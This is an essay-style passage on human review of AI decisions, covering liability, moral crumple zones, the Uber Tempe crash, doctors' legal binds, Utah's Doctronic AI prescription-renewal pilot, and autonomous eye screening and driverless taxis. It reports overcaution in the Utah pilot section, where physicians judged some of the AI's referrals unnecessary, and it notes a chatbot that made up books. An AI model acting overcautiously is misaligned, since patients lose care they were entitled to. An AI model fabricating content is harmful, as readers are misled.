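Supporters of review by an accountable professional argue that personal liability makes the reviewer careful. A radiologist who signs a bad report can be sued, lose her reputation and, in extreme cases, lose her licence. Software faces none of these penalties, and its maker may never hear about one missed tumour among thousands of films. The licence also gives the radiologist some independence from her employer. If managers tell her to sign reports faster than she can read them, she has a personal reason to refuse.

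The patient also gains someone to question. He can ask why a doctor thought a shadow was harmless, and complain to her licensing board if the answer is poor. Many patients never meet the radiologist, so the person they question is often the doctor who ordered the X-ray. Having someone to question is valuable, but that person doesn't have to be the one who checks the AI's reading.

Liability can encourage a reviewer to take more care only if she is able to. Crootof and colleagues accept that a human may fairly be held responsible if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. In Doctorow's example, the reviewer has 29 seconds for each film, and the threat of a lawsuit gives her no more time. It may instead lead her to order a CT scan for every doubtful shadow, which protects her but exposes many healthy patients to radiation and worry.

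The AMA also wants to limit physicians' liability. Its standing policy is that a physician who had no reason to doubt a tool's quality or safety should not be liable for how it performs. Its later proposals would divide accountability partly by who controls the risk, according to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, and make vendors liable for defective products, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. This is fair to a physician who could not have known about a fault. But when software misses a tumour and a radiologist signs the report, the tool and her review have both failed. She has less financial reason to check the tool if the courts readily attribute such errors to it.

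### Which jobs require approval of every case

Several of the nine jobs do not require a person to approve each case, and an institution can do some of them better. Suppose software misses 5% of tumours in men and 10% in women. A radiologist who sees one film at a time is unlikely to notice the difference, but a hospital that compares a year's results can find it. Gaube and colleagues similarly leave checks of fairness between groups to longer-term monitoring of many decisions. Someone who can stop a faulty system doesn't have to approve its normal output. A computer can provide friction by holding a large payment for an hour.

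An explanation can often wait until somebody asks for it. AMA policy would let patients request an additional review by a licensed clinician when AI has affected their care. That may be enough if dignity means having a chance to contest a decision. A stricter view is that dignity means a machine should never decide alone about a person, which would require somebody to take part in every decision, however accurate the machine is. EU data-protection law is closer to the stricter view because it restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, such as the refusal of credit.

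A legislature can also require a human decision-maker only for decisions that hurt someone. Pierce describes a 2025 Texas law that forbids insurers from using AI to make, "wholly or partly", a finding that care is medically unnecessary or experimental. The ban does not cover approvals. This suits insurance, where a wrong refusal is the error most likely to harm the patient, but it would be a poor rule for X-rays, where the most dangerous error is mistakenly reporting that nothing is wrong.

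The best reason to review every case is to correct errors before they do harm. An audit mostly helps later patients. In the invented hospital described earlier, the software makes 10 errors a year in 20,000 films. If radiologists audited a random 1,000 of those films and recognised every error they saw, they would find half an error a year on average, and none in three years out of five. If the software became ten times worse, they would find about five a year and could raise the alarm. At the original error rate, a reviewer who caught a quarter of all the errors would help two or three patients a year, but she would have to look at all 20,000 films, 20 times as many as in the audit.

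A clinician's knowledge of the patient is also hard to replace. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion. A physician who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions would question the estimate. A hospital could add a question about transfusions to its forms, but it can't foresee every fact that might matter. The physician who discusses the treatment with the patient is well placed to make this correction, even if she can't check the software's other calculations.

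In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2025) accepts that clinicians may know things about their patients and hospitals that regulators do not. But Price, who also co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*, argues that the present system leaves clinicians too much of the work of making AI safe, and that research shows they are poorly prepared for it. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, they lack time and knowledge of AI, are prone to automation bias, and often fail to identify flawed models even with tools that explain the output. One pneumonia program worked at the hospital where its developers trained it but failed elsewhere because it had learned features of the first hospital's surroundings. A doctor at a second hospital would struggle to discover this from one patient's result, but a trial on a few hundred local X-rays could reveal it.

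For now, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited jobs, with training and continued monitoring of the AI. In the long term, he wants the FDA to require tests of how well a product works with minimal oversight, and experts to check random samples once it is in use. Institutional review could still leave physicians in charge. *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* (Gold, 2026) proposed that the AMA recommend regular physician-led meetings to review the outcomes of every patient whose care involved AI recommendations.

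Price and the AMA differ most over places with few doctors. Small and poorly funded hospitals often cannot afford to test AI themselves, so they depend most on their clinicians, who are also likely to be the most rushed. Price hopes that AI that can work safely without an expert would bring better care to such places. Under the AMA's definition of a qualified human, a clinic without a radiologist could use AI to read an X-ray only if a suitable physician elsewhere had time to review the AI's reading.

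## The case that the reviewer takes the blame without preventing the harm

Price complains that clinicians do too much of the work of making medical AI safe. Other critics go further and think the person who checks an AI's output often can't stop its errors and is mainly there to take the blame. If they are right, having a reviewer protects the company behind the system more than it protects the patient.

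### Moral crumple zones

The front of a modern car crumples in a crash to absorb the force and protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) applied this idea to people who operate automated systems. When such a system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish thinks this happens because engineers have moved control to the machine while responsibility has stayed with the person. American aviation rules, for example, have for decades made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, although the autopilot now does most of the flying.

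One of her main cases is Air France Flight 447, which left Brazil for France in 2009 with 228 people on board. In normal flight, an Airbus's computer overrides any move by the pilot that would make the plane stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. During the flight, ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot can't work without a speed reading, so it handed control to the pilots, and the protection against stalling ended at the same moment. One of the two junior pilots, probably in panic, pulled the nose up, although getting out of a stall requires pointing it down. The angle between the wings and the air, which should have been about 3 degrees, rose to 23 and later to 41.

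The cockpit's design made recovery harder. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with his control stick, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back, and neither knew. At 41 degrees the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the stall warning returned. The plane hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze, and everyone on board died.

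French investigators named several causes, including the feedback the pilots got from the aircraft, their training and their response. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing and had begun to replace the tubes, though not yet on this plane. When regulators certify an autopilot, they count it as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so by their rules only the pilots could have failed.

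A few accidents and some headlines can't establish how often operators take the blame unfairly, and these pilots did make a terrible mistake. Elish was also writing about public opinion, not legal liability. She describes one case in which the press blamed the computer rather than the operators. In the mid-1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians had seen no sign of a fault, and by the time the public heard of the accidents, investigators had spent months tracing the fault to the manufacturer. A missed tumour resembles both cases in part. It comes to light slowly, as the overdoses did, but the radiologist had the image in front of her and signed the report.

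### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, a human on the loop.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at 45 miles an hour when its sensors detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact and roughly 100 metres away. Fortune (2019) reported that the software first classified her as a vehicle and then reclassified her several times, and that Uber had not designed it to allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The software never predicted her path. By the time it detected that a collision was imminent, the car could no longer avoid her within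 Uber's braking limits. Uber had left emergency braking to the driver and had switched off the collision warning and automatic brakes that Volvo had built into the car.

Vasquez was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The NTSB gave the driver's distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks badly, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Streetsblog reports that the test programme had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff. It also cites Bloomberg's report that Uber had cut its test drivers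 from two per car to one five months before the crash. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of such tests and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* reports that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

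The lawyer Nanda Min Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, calls Vasquez a "liability sponge" who took the blame for a badly designed system. The evidence only partly supports this. The NTSB's report, which came out after Elish's paper, is more critical of the driver than the idea of a crumple zone suggests, because she probably could have prevented the death. But Uber also contributed, and only the driver got a criminal record. Uber did pay the family, so the driver was a crumple zone for punishment and reputation, but not for money.

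The prosecution also can't explain the improvements that followed the crash. Well before prosecutors charged Vasquez, Uber had made Volvo's warning and braking systems available again during automated driving. It had also told the NTSB that its new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The NTSB addressed its recommendations to regulators, state officials and Uber. It asked Arizona to require a plan for dealing with inattentive drivers before anyone tests an automated car there.

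### Requiring what people can't do

Critics of laws that require human oversight complain that people can't do the job the law gives them. Htin argues that such laws require a person to be present without making sure that she can oversee anything. In some cases nobody could. If a hospital buys software because it detects patterns in the pixels that no human eye can see, a radiologist can order another test, but she can't check the AI's reasoning against the image. Htin concludes that a regulator who requires people to do a task they can't reliably perform is in effect ordering them to breach their duty.

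The other complaint is that requiring human review makes bad systems look acceptable. Suppose some software misses 20 of every 100 tumours, and a hospital buys it expecting a radiologist to check every scan. If managers assume that she will catch nine in ten of the software's misses, they expect two tumours to get through. If she catches only a quarter, 15 get through. Without the promised review, the hospital might have refused to buy the software. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues made a similar criticism in the Lancet in June 2026. According to HIFA's *Who's really in the loop* (2026), they consider human review of medical AI more "symbolic reassurance" than real protection, because it often becomes a quick approval under time pressure.

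In *Humans Outside the Loop*, the law professor Charlotte Tschider (2024) explains how having a human in the loop can help a company in court. Defendants have long blamed injuries on human error, and a human overseer gives them more chances to do so. The overseer may even be the customer. If a contract requires the buyer to supervise the product and it injures her, a court may reduce her compensation because she failed to supervise it properly. In a minority of American states, a claimant who is even slightly at fault can receive nothing. Tschider worries more that nobody then examines the product. A trial about whether the user was paying attention may never cover whether the developers tested their software.

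These complaints depend on each other. If reviewers caught nearly every error, a hospital would be right to rely on them and the reassurance would be justified. The strength of the criticism therefore depends on the share of errors reviewers catch, which researchers can measure.

### The reading list

In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, Doctorow (2025) uses the term "reverse centaur" for a person who serves a machine. Such a person has to meet a production quota and also takes the blame for the machine's mistakes. The paper gives a low-stakes example. In 2025 the publisher Hearst put out a summer reading guide that recommended books a chatbot had made up. Readers mocked the freelance writer whose name was on the list, and he apologised.

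Jason Koebler, a journalist at 404 Media, then noticed that the same man had written nearly all of the 64-page supplement. As an intern at the Washington Monthly, Koebler had worked on similar lists in a team of three interns, supervised by an experienced journalist and supported by a fact-checking department. Doctorow concludes that the freelancer's real job was to take the blame for the AI's mistakes, making him what Dan Davies calls an "accountability sink". Doctorow doesn't know whether anyone told the man to use AI, but he thinks no one person could have done so much work without it.

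Doctorow contrasts this with his own use of AI. He couldn't remember which podcast a quotation came from, so he had a program transcribe 30 hours of recordings, searched the text and listened to the passage to make sure. He set his own pace, and the check took moments. The freelancer had far more to check, though he could have found out in a minute whether any one book existed. He deserves some of the blame, and so does whoever assigned him a whole department's work.

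### The doctor's bind

Doctors complain that they can be blamed whichever way they decide. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in the BMJ article *Clinician in the loop*, give the example of an endocrinologist who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid by ultrasound. She judges it a harmless cyst, but the AI flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the AI's view, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and if the AI was right, she may be liable for delaying his treatment.

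In June 2026 the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims and complaints, made the same point about British law. Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) sets out the bind, which fits into a table:

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The doctor follows it** | The patient benefits | The patient may sue her for trusting it |
| **The doctor rejects it** | The patient may sue her for ignoring it | She prevents a harm, perhaps without anyone noticing |

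Htin describes the same bind among social workers who use software to predict which children are in danger. If they override it and a child dies, people blame them for ignoring the data. If they follow it and it discriminates, people blame them for the discrimination.

A doctor who asks a colleague for a second opinion is in a similar position, but she can ask him to explain his reasoning, and the patient can sue him too if he was careless. The doctor's legal position is also better than the table suggests, because a reasonable decision that turns out badly isn't negligent. Medical Protection says doctors could face "allegations of negligence", but not every allegation succeeds. Researchers have used mock juries to test which choice people punish more.

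The bind matters for safety even if few doctors lose in court. In the thyroid example, agreeing with the AI is less work than disagreeing. A tired doctor who fears a legal claim may go along with the AI, and then her review no longer adds an independent opinion.

Medical Protection describes two invented cases. In one, an AI wrongly recommends a higher dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, for a woman who has recently had diarrhoea and vomiting. Her family doctor agrees, and a week later she is in hospital with a serious bleed. In the other, an AI finds nothing wrong on a man's chest X-ray. This reassures the radiologist, who reports no significant abnormality, and six months later the man has incurable lung cancer. Medical Protection thinks the doctor and the developer should both be liable in each case.

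Both doctors deserve some of the blame. Illness of that kind can change the effect of warfarin, which a family doctor should know, and the man's first X-ray showed an abnormality that should have led to more tests. The cases are a stronger argument for making the developer share the cost than for excusing the doctor from it. At present the developer may well pay nothing, because British product liability law probably doesn't cover standalone software.

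Medical Protection helps its members with claims, so it has an interest in the matter. Its warning that clinicians could be "wholly liable" also needs qualifying, because its deputy medical director, Sarah Townley, points out in *"Widening gulf" between AI and the law* (2026) that taxpayers would ultimately pay for claims against the National Health Service (NHS), while doctors in private practice rely on their own cover. An NHS doctor is therefore more likely to lose her reputation or spend months under investigation than to lose her savings. The health department told Pulse (2026), a magazine for family doctors, that it would review the recommendations and that the body that handles NHS claims was drafting guidance on AI.

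### When blame is fair

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen on what makes a clinician's oversight meaningful. They say the clinician needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and the practical ability to intervene. Crootof and colleagues set much the same conditions for holding a reviewer responsible, but fair blame also requires that the reviewer had a real alternative to going along with the system.

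Suppose a radiologist needs ten minutes to read a scan properly, but her hospital allows her two. She knows how to read scans and has the authority to change any report, but she lacks the time, and nobody may have told her which tumours the software tends to miss. The hospital expects her to read 240 scans in an eight-hour day. If she read each one properly, she would finish 48 and leave 192 patients waiting.

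Whether the reviewer has a real alternative depends on her employer. If managers listen to complaints about workload, or can't easily replace her, she can refuse to work at that speed. But refusing doesn't help the patients if it only means that nobody looks at the scans.

It would be fair to blame her for missing a tumour that a competent radiologist would spot in two minutes. If finding it takes eight minutes, whoever set the quota deserves most of the blame. But she also signs the reports. If other doctors take her signature to mean that she has read the whole scan, she is misleading them, and she could write instead that she only briefly checked the AI's findings.

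The Tempe crash shows a gap in these conditions. The NTSB ruled out Vasquez's experience and her knowledge of the system as factors. She had the authority to brake, and probably the time, but she wasn't paying attention, and people can't stay attentive for hours just by deciding to. A fair judgement of a reviewer therefore also has to consider whether a normal person could stay alert for a whole shift. A driver who chooses to look at her phone is still responsible, but so in part is the company, because it could predict that some drivers would do this when alone in a car that nearly always drives itself.

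### Keeping the reviewer and fixing the job

Defenders of human review can answer that much of this criticizes bad staffing. A radiologist with two minutes per scan would do poor work even without AI, but that would be no reason for hospitals to stop employing radiologists. Koebler's old team at the Washington Monthly would probably have caught the invented books.

Despite his criticism, Htin draws a similar conclusion. He wants courts to treat an organisation as negligent if it puts a person in the loop without designing the job around what people can do. For example, a judge might have to write down her reasons before seeing a risk score. Staff could practise on cases where the AI fails, and the software could warn them when a case is unlike the data it learned from.

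This addresses the complaint about time better than the complaint about attention. Even with ten minutes per scan, a radiologist may stop expecting errors if they are rare. The staffing is also deliberate if the hospital bought the AI to save on radiologists' time. Htin's proposals would make review more expensive, so such a hospital has a reason to resist them.

Defenders also warn that releasing reviewers, such as radiologists, from liability would weaken their motive to take care and deprive patients of a defendant they can find. Fiona Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, written for the patent and trade mark attorneys Marks & Clerk, points out that patients cannot choose which AI their hospital uses and that its maker may be abroad or insolvent. She thinks negligence law is flexible enough to divide the blame between a hospital that introduced the AI carelessly and a maker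 that exaggerated what it could do. But courts have decided too few such cases for anyone to know what standard they will apply.

Medical Protection wants developers to share liability with doctors, but it isn't asking for doctors to be exempt. Medical Brief reports that Medical Protection's guidance on safe practice still emphasises that a clinician should sign off the AI's output. Few people in this dispute would exempt the reviewer entirely, and they disagree mainly about how much the other parties should pay. If the law did exempt reviewers, patients would lose more protection where radiologists have time to read each scan properly than where they have two minutes.

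## The case for unsupervised use with a liable developer or operator

If a radiologist with two minutes per scan adds little, a hospital could let the software report alone and have the company behind it pay for its mistakes. People who favour this would allow it only if the developer proves the system on one narrow job, designs it to pass doubtful cases to a person, and keeps checking its results. They think software working alone under these conditions can be safer than no service at all, and safer than software with a reviewer, who may change a correct answer to a wrong one and whose presence gives the developer an excuse for weak testing.

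Comparing AI with no service matters most where professionals are scarce. As an invented example, suppose 100,000 patients need a repeat prescription, and one in 200 of those who run out of their medicine comes to serious harm.

| Per 100,000 patients | Doctors renew | Software renews |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who run out | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Serious harm from running out | 50 | 10 |
| Serious harm from wrong renewals | 20 | 50 |
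| Total serious harm | 70 | 60 |

The software makes two and a half times as many dangerous renewals as the doctors but still does less harm, because fewer patients go without their medicine. It loses this advantage if its rate of dangerous renewals rises above 60 in 100,000. The case for unsupervised use therefore depends on evidence that the rate is within that limit, and on somebody compensating the 50 patients.

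### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing this on real patients. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend state rules so that a company can test a product, an arrangement often called a regulatory sandbox. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, a New York start-up that offers an AI health assistant and video visits with doctors. The agreement lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions that a licensed professional has already written. In January 2026 the state announced the pilot in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) and argued that faster renewals would mean fewer missed doses and fewer avoidable hospital visits.

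Utah published its contract with Doctronic, including the company's proposal, as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Under the proposal, a patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription database, and asks whether the drug is working, whether she has side effects, what else she takes, and whether her health has changed. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy. If they conflict or suggest a complication, it refers her to a doctor. She or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point. Each renewal costs the patient $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

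The software may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid painkiller. Doctronic also left out injected drugs. The contract lists 192 drugs, but the state later removed two: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat, and a headache remedy containing butalbital. The rest range in risk from vitamin D, where a wrong renewal will rarely hurt anyone, to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, where it can cause a fatal bleed. They also include melatonin, hay fever tablets, antidepressants, and diabetes drugs that can push blood sugar too low.

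The contract reduces human review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Prescription renewals have a human in the loop only in phase one. After that they are fully automated, so a physician who finds a mistake may have to call a patient who has already taken the pills.

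### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, all from phase one. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the percentages, which for every 1,000 requests work out roughly as follows:

| Per 1,000 requests | |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| – first physician agreed | 655 |
| – first physician wanted more information, second was satisfied | 43 |
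| – neither physician was satisfied | 22 |
| AI referred the case to a physician | 280 |
| – physician agreed with the referral | 193 |
| – physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97%. The second figure is biased in the software's favor because a second physician looked only at cases where the first had wanted more information, so the extra review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second physicians had also looked at the 655 approved renewals, they would probably have questioned some of them.

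The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports a fairer comparison, in which physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the AI's decisions looked normal to doctors, but weaker evidence that they were safe, because the physicians judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, the reviewing physician might never learn of them.

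The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. They may have been honest, but the company needs high agreement before it can stop paying them to read every case. The state has since begun an independent evaluation to validate the reported data. In JAMA Health Forum in March, Stanford's Michelle Mello had criticised the lack of any plan for one. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises her criticism.

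The cautious referrals also have drawbacks. Nearly a third of the patients whom the AI sent to a doctor didn't need to go, in the doctor's opinion, and some of them may have run out of medicine while they waited. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's comment that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the software to approve more renewals. That would help some of the 87 patients who were referred unnecessarily, but it might harm some of the 193 who did need to see a doctor.

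About three months after the launch, no one had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its software and its physicians as carrying at most "minor-to-moderate" risk. But the state had no robust evidence of benefit at that point, because it had postponed measuring most outcomes until later phases. The pilot's main justification, that patients would miss fewer doses, was therefore still untested.

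### The licensing board's objection

Utah's doctors learned of the pilot after it had begun. On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check whether the drug still works. Otherwise a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

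The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that medical professionals had vetted the plan, that the AI asks about the same things a physician would, and that a physician was still approving every renewal. That last safeguard applies only to phase one, and the board was worried about what comes after it.

The two sides also differ about what doctors do now. Doctronic's proposal claims that clinicians often renew a prescription without contact with the patient, or after a standard set of questions. If so, the software may ask more than many patients are asked today. The board instead describes how renewals should be done. When the state considered in May whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's existing health record, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared the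 software's information with what clinicians across the country usually have when they renew a prescription.

Even perfunctory renewals have a side benefit, because doctors use an expiring prescription to bring patients in. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the example of a patient who comes for a renewal and mentions a headache or a rash. The clinician then works out whether the drug is causing it. The contract limits how many renewals patients can have before they must see a clinician, so they lose some of these visits but not all.

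The board got part of what it wanted, and now has a working group that meets regularly with the state's AI office. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that when Utah later allowed another company, Nolla Health, to prescribe acne treatments, the board chose a physician to oversee the reviews. Doctronic's reviewers at first had no board-chosen physician overseeing them.

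In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) still described a pilot in which a doctor approves every renewal. The first term of the agreement ended that month, and the state had to decide whether to extend it. So although Doctronic is the best-known American example of AI prescribing without a doctor, a doctor checked every case behind its published results.

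### What 250 clean cases can prove

Suppose the physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error. If the software's true rate of serious error is *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For small *p*, it is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 250 clean cases, the upper limit is 3/250, or 1.2%. The software may be far better than that, but 250 cases are too few to show it.

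| Clean cases | Serious error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A rate of 1.2% would mean 1,200 dangerous renewals among the 100,000 patients in the example above, where the software had to stay below 60. The developer would need about 5,000 clean cases to show that the software meets that limit, but phases one and two together provide only 1,250.

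It also matters which 250 cases are counted. Under the contract, they are the first 250 patients, whatever drug they take. Becker's Hospital Review reported in January that the threshold was 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the state changed the rule. The pilot used to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of drugs advances separately after 250 prescriptions of its own, if the state approves.

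The change is an improvement. Under the old rule, 250 clean cases might have included 60 for blood pressure and four for blood thinners, and four clean cases prove almost nothing. The contract sorts its drugs into nine classes, including one for drugs that prevent clots. If the state uses those classes as its groups, physicians will review at least 2,250 renewals before the last group advances. But the limit for each class is still 1.2%, which is much less reassuring for apixaban, a blood thinner, than for vitamins.

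The calculation also assumes that the reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice half, a clean record rules out only rates above 2.4%. And a reviewer who reads the case on the day can't see harm that appears months later, as when a patient's kidneys slowly fail on a drug and nobody repeats the blood test.

Before Nolla Health's acne software can move to lighter review, Utah requires it to agree with physicians in at least 95% of cases and never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that rules a patient out, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Doctronic would fail the same 95% test if only the first physician's opinion counted (91% agreement), but pass if agreement with either of two physicians was enough (97%). HealthDay reports that Nolla's first phase covers 100 patients, so even a clean record would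 leave an upper limit of 3% on the error rate. That risk is easier to accept for acne creams, whose usual side effects are redness and peeling.

### Who answers for a wrong renewal

The Utah contract leaves patients free to sue Doctronic and requires the company to cover any claims against the state offices that signed it. Mello objected in March that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. The state now bars participating companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or self-insure.

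Becker's Hospital Review reported in January that Doctronic had bought malpractice cover that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. This protects patients better than self-insurance, because a start-up that harms many patients at once may not have enough money to pay them. Cover of this kind has limits too.

A physician is still involved, at least nominally. Every prescription carries the name and licence number of a doctor employed by the company, and the state calls her an "accountable practitioner". In phase three, she will be named on renewals she has never seen. Under the contract, state licensing officials agreed not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, provided she has no direct contact with the patient, but a patient could still sue her.

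The clinician named on the prescription differs from the radiologist with two minutes per scan because her employer doesn't expect her to catch the error, and her licence is mostly safe. But her name then seems to add little beyond giving the pharmacist someone to ring. Putting the company's name on the prescription would be more honest, but federal and state laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah has waived its own rules, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

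### Screening diabetic eyes without an eye doctor

Another kind of medical software has worked without a reviewer for much longer. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness. Treatment works best before the patient notices anything, so patients should have their eyes checked regularly, but many never see an eye doctor. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which analyses photographs taken in an ordinary clinic and, without a clinician interpreting them first, either refers the patient to a specialist or advises another check in a year.

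Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the trial behind that decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes who were not known to have the eye disease, at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after brief training. Specialists at an independent centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes without seeing the software's answers.

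The software detected 87.2% of patients who had more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others (its specificity). Both results beat targets the researchers had set in advance. The software could not produce a result for about 4% of patients. The independent grading matters because Abràmoff founded the company. It also makes this a better test than Utah's, in which physicians judged the AI's answers from the AI's own notes.

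Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease. The software would find 174 of them, miss 26, and send about 74 healthy people to a specialist. A specialist who never made a mistake would find all 200 if every patient came to her, but only 100 if half of them did. Patients the software misses can also be tested again the next year, which is often soon enough because the disease usually develops slowly, whereas a delay in finding a lung tumour is more dangerous.

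In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) tested whether the software gets more people examined. They randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI test during their clinic visit or the usual referral to an eye doctor. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had been tested, compared with 22% of the others. Of the 25 people the AI flagged, 16 saw a specialist. The trial was small and measured visits, not eyesight, but it supports the claim that a fallible test can help patients more than a better one if more of them get it.

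The maker of IDx-DR accepted liability for its software's diagnoses and took out malpractice insurance. It could do this partly because the software's job is narrow. The software checks one type of photograph for one disease and refers everybody it flags to a specialist. The maker isn't to blame if a clinic never tells a patient her result. The software also doesn't look for other eye diseases, so a patient who takes a clear result to mean that her eyes are healthy has misunderstood it.

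### Driverless taxis

Waymo's taxis do a far broader job, their errors can kill people, and they have a much longer record. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. They also had 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury, though this figure has a wide margin of error because such crashes are rare.

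Waymo's staff wrote the study, and the choice of baseline affects the result. They took the human figures from police reports, corrected them for unreported injuries, and adjusted for where in each city the taxis drove. They left out motorways. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars with poor brakes, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo's remote staff can advise a car that runs into difficulty, but they don't watch and approve every manoeuvre.

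*Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024), a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, instead counted insurance claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles. It found two injury claims, where human drivers would have produced about 26. This study is also partly Waymo's own work, but Waymo has less control over the count because claims come from people outside the company.

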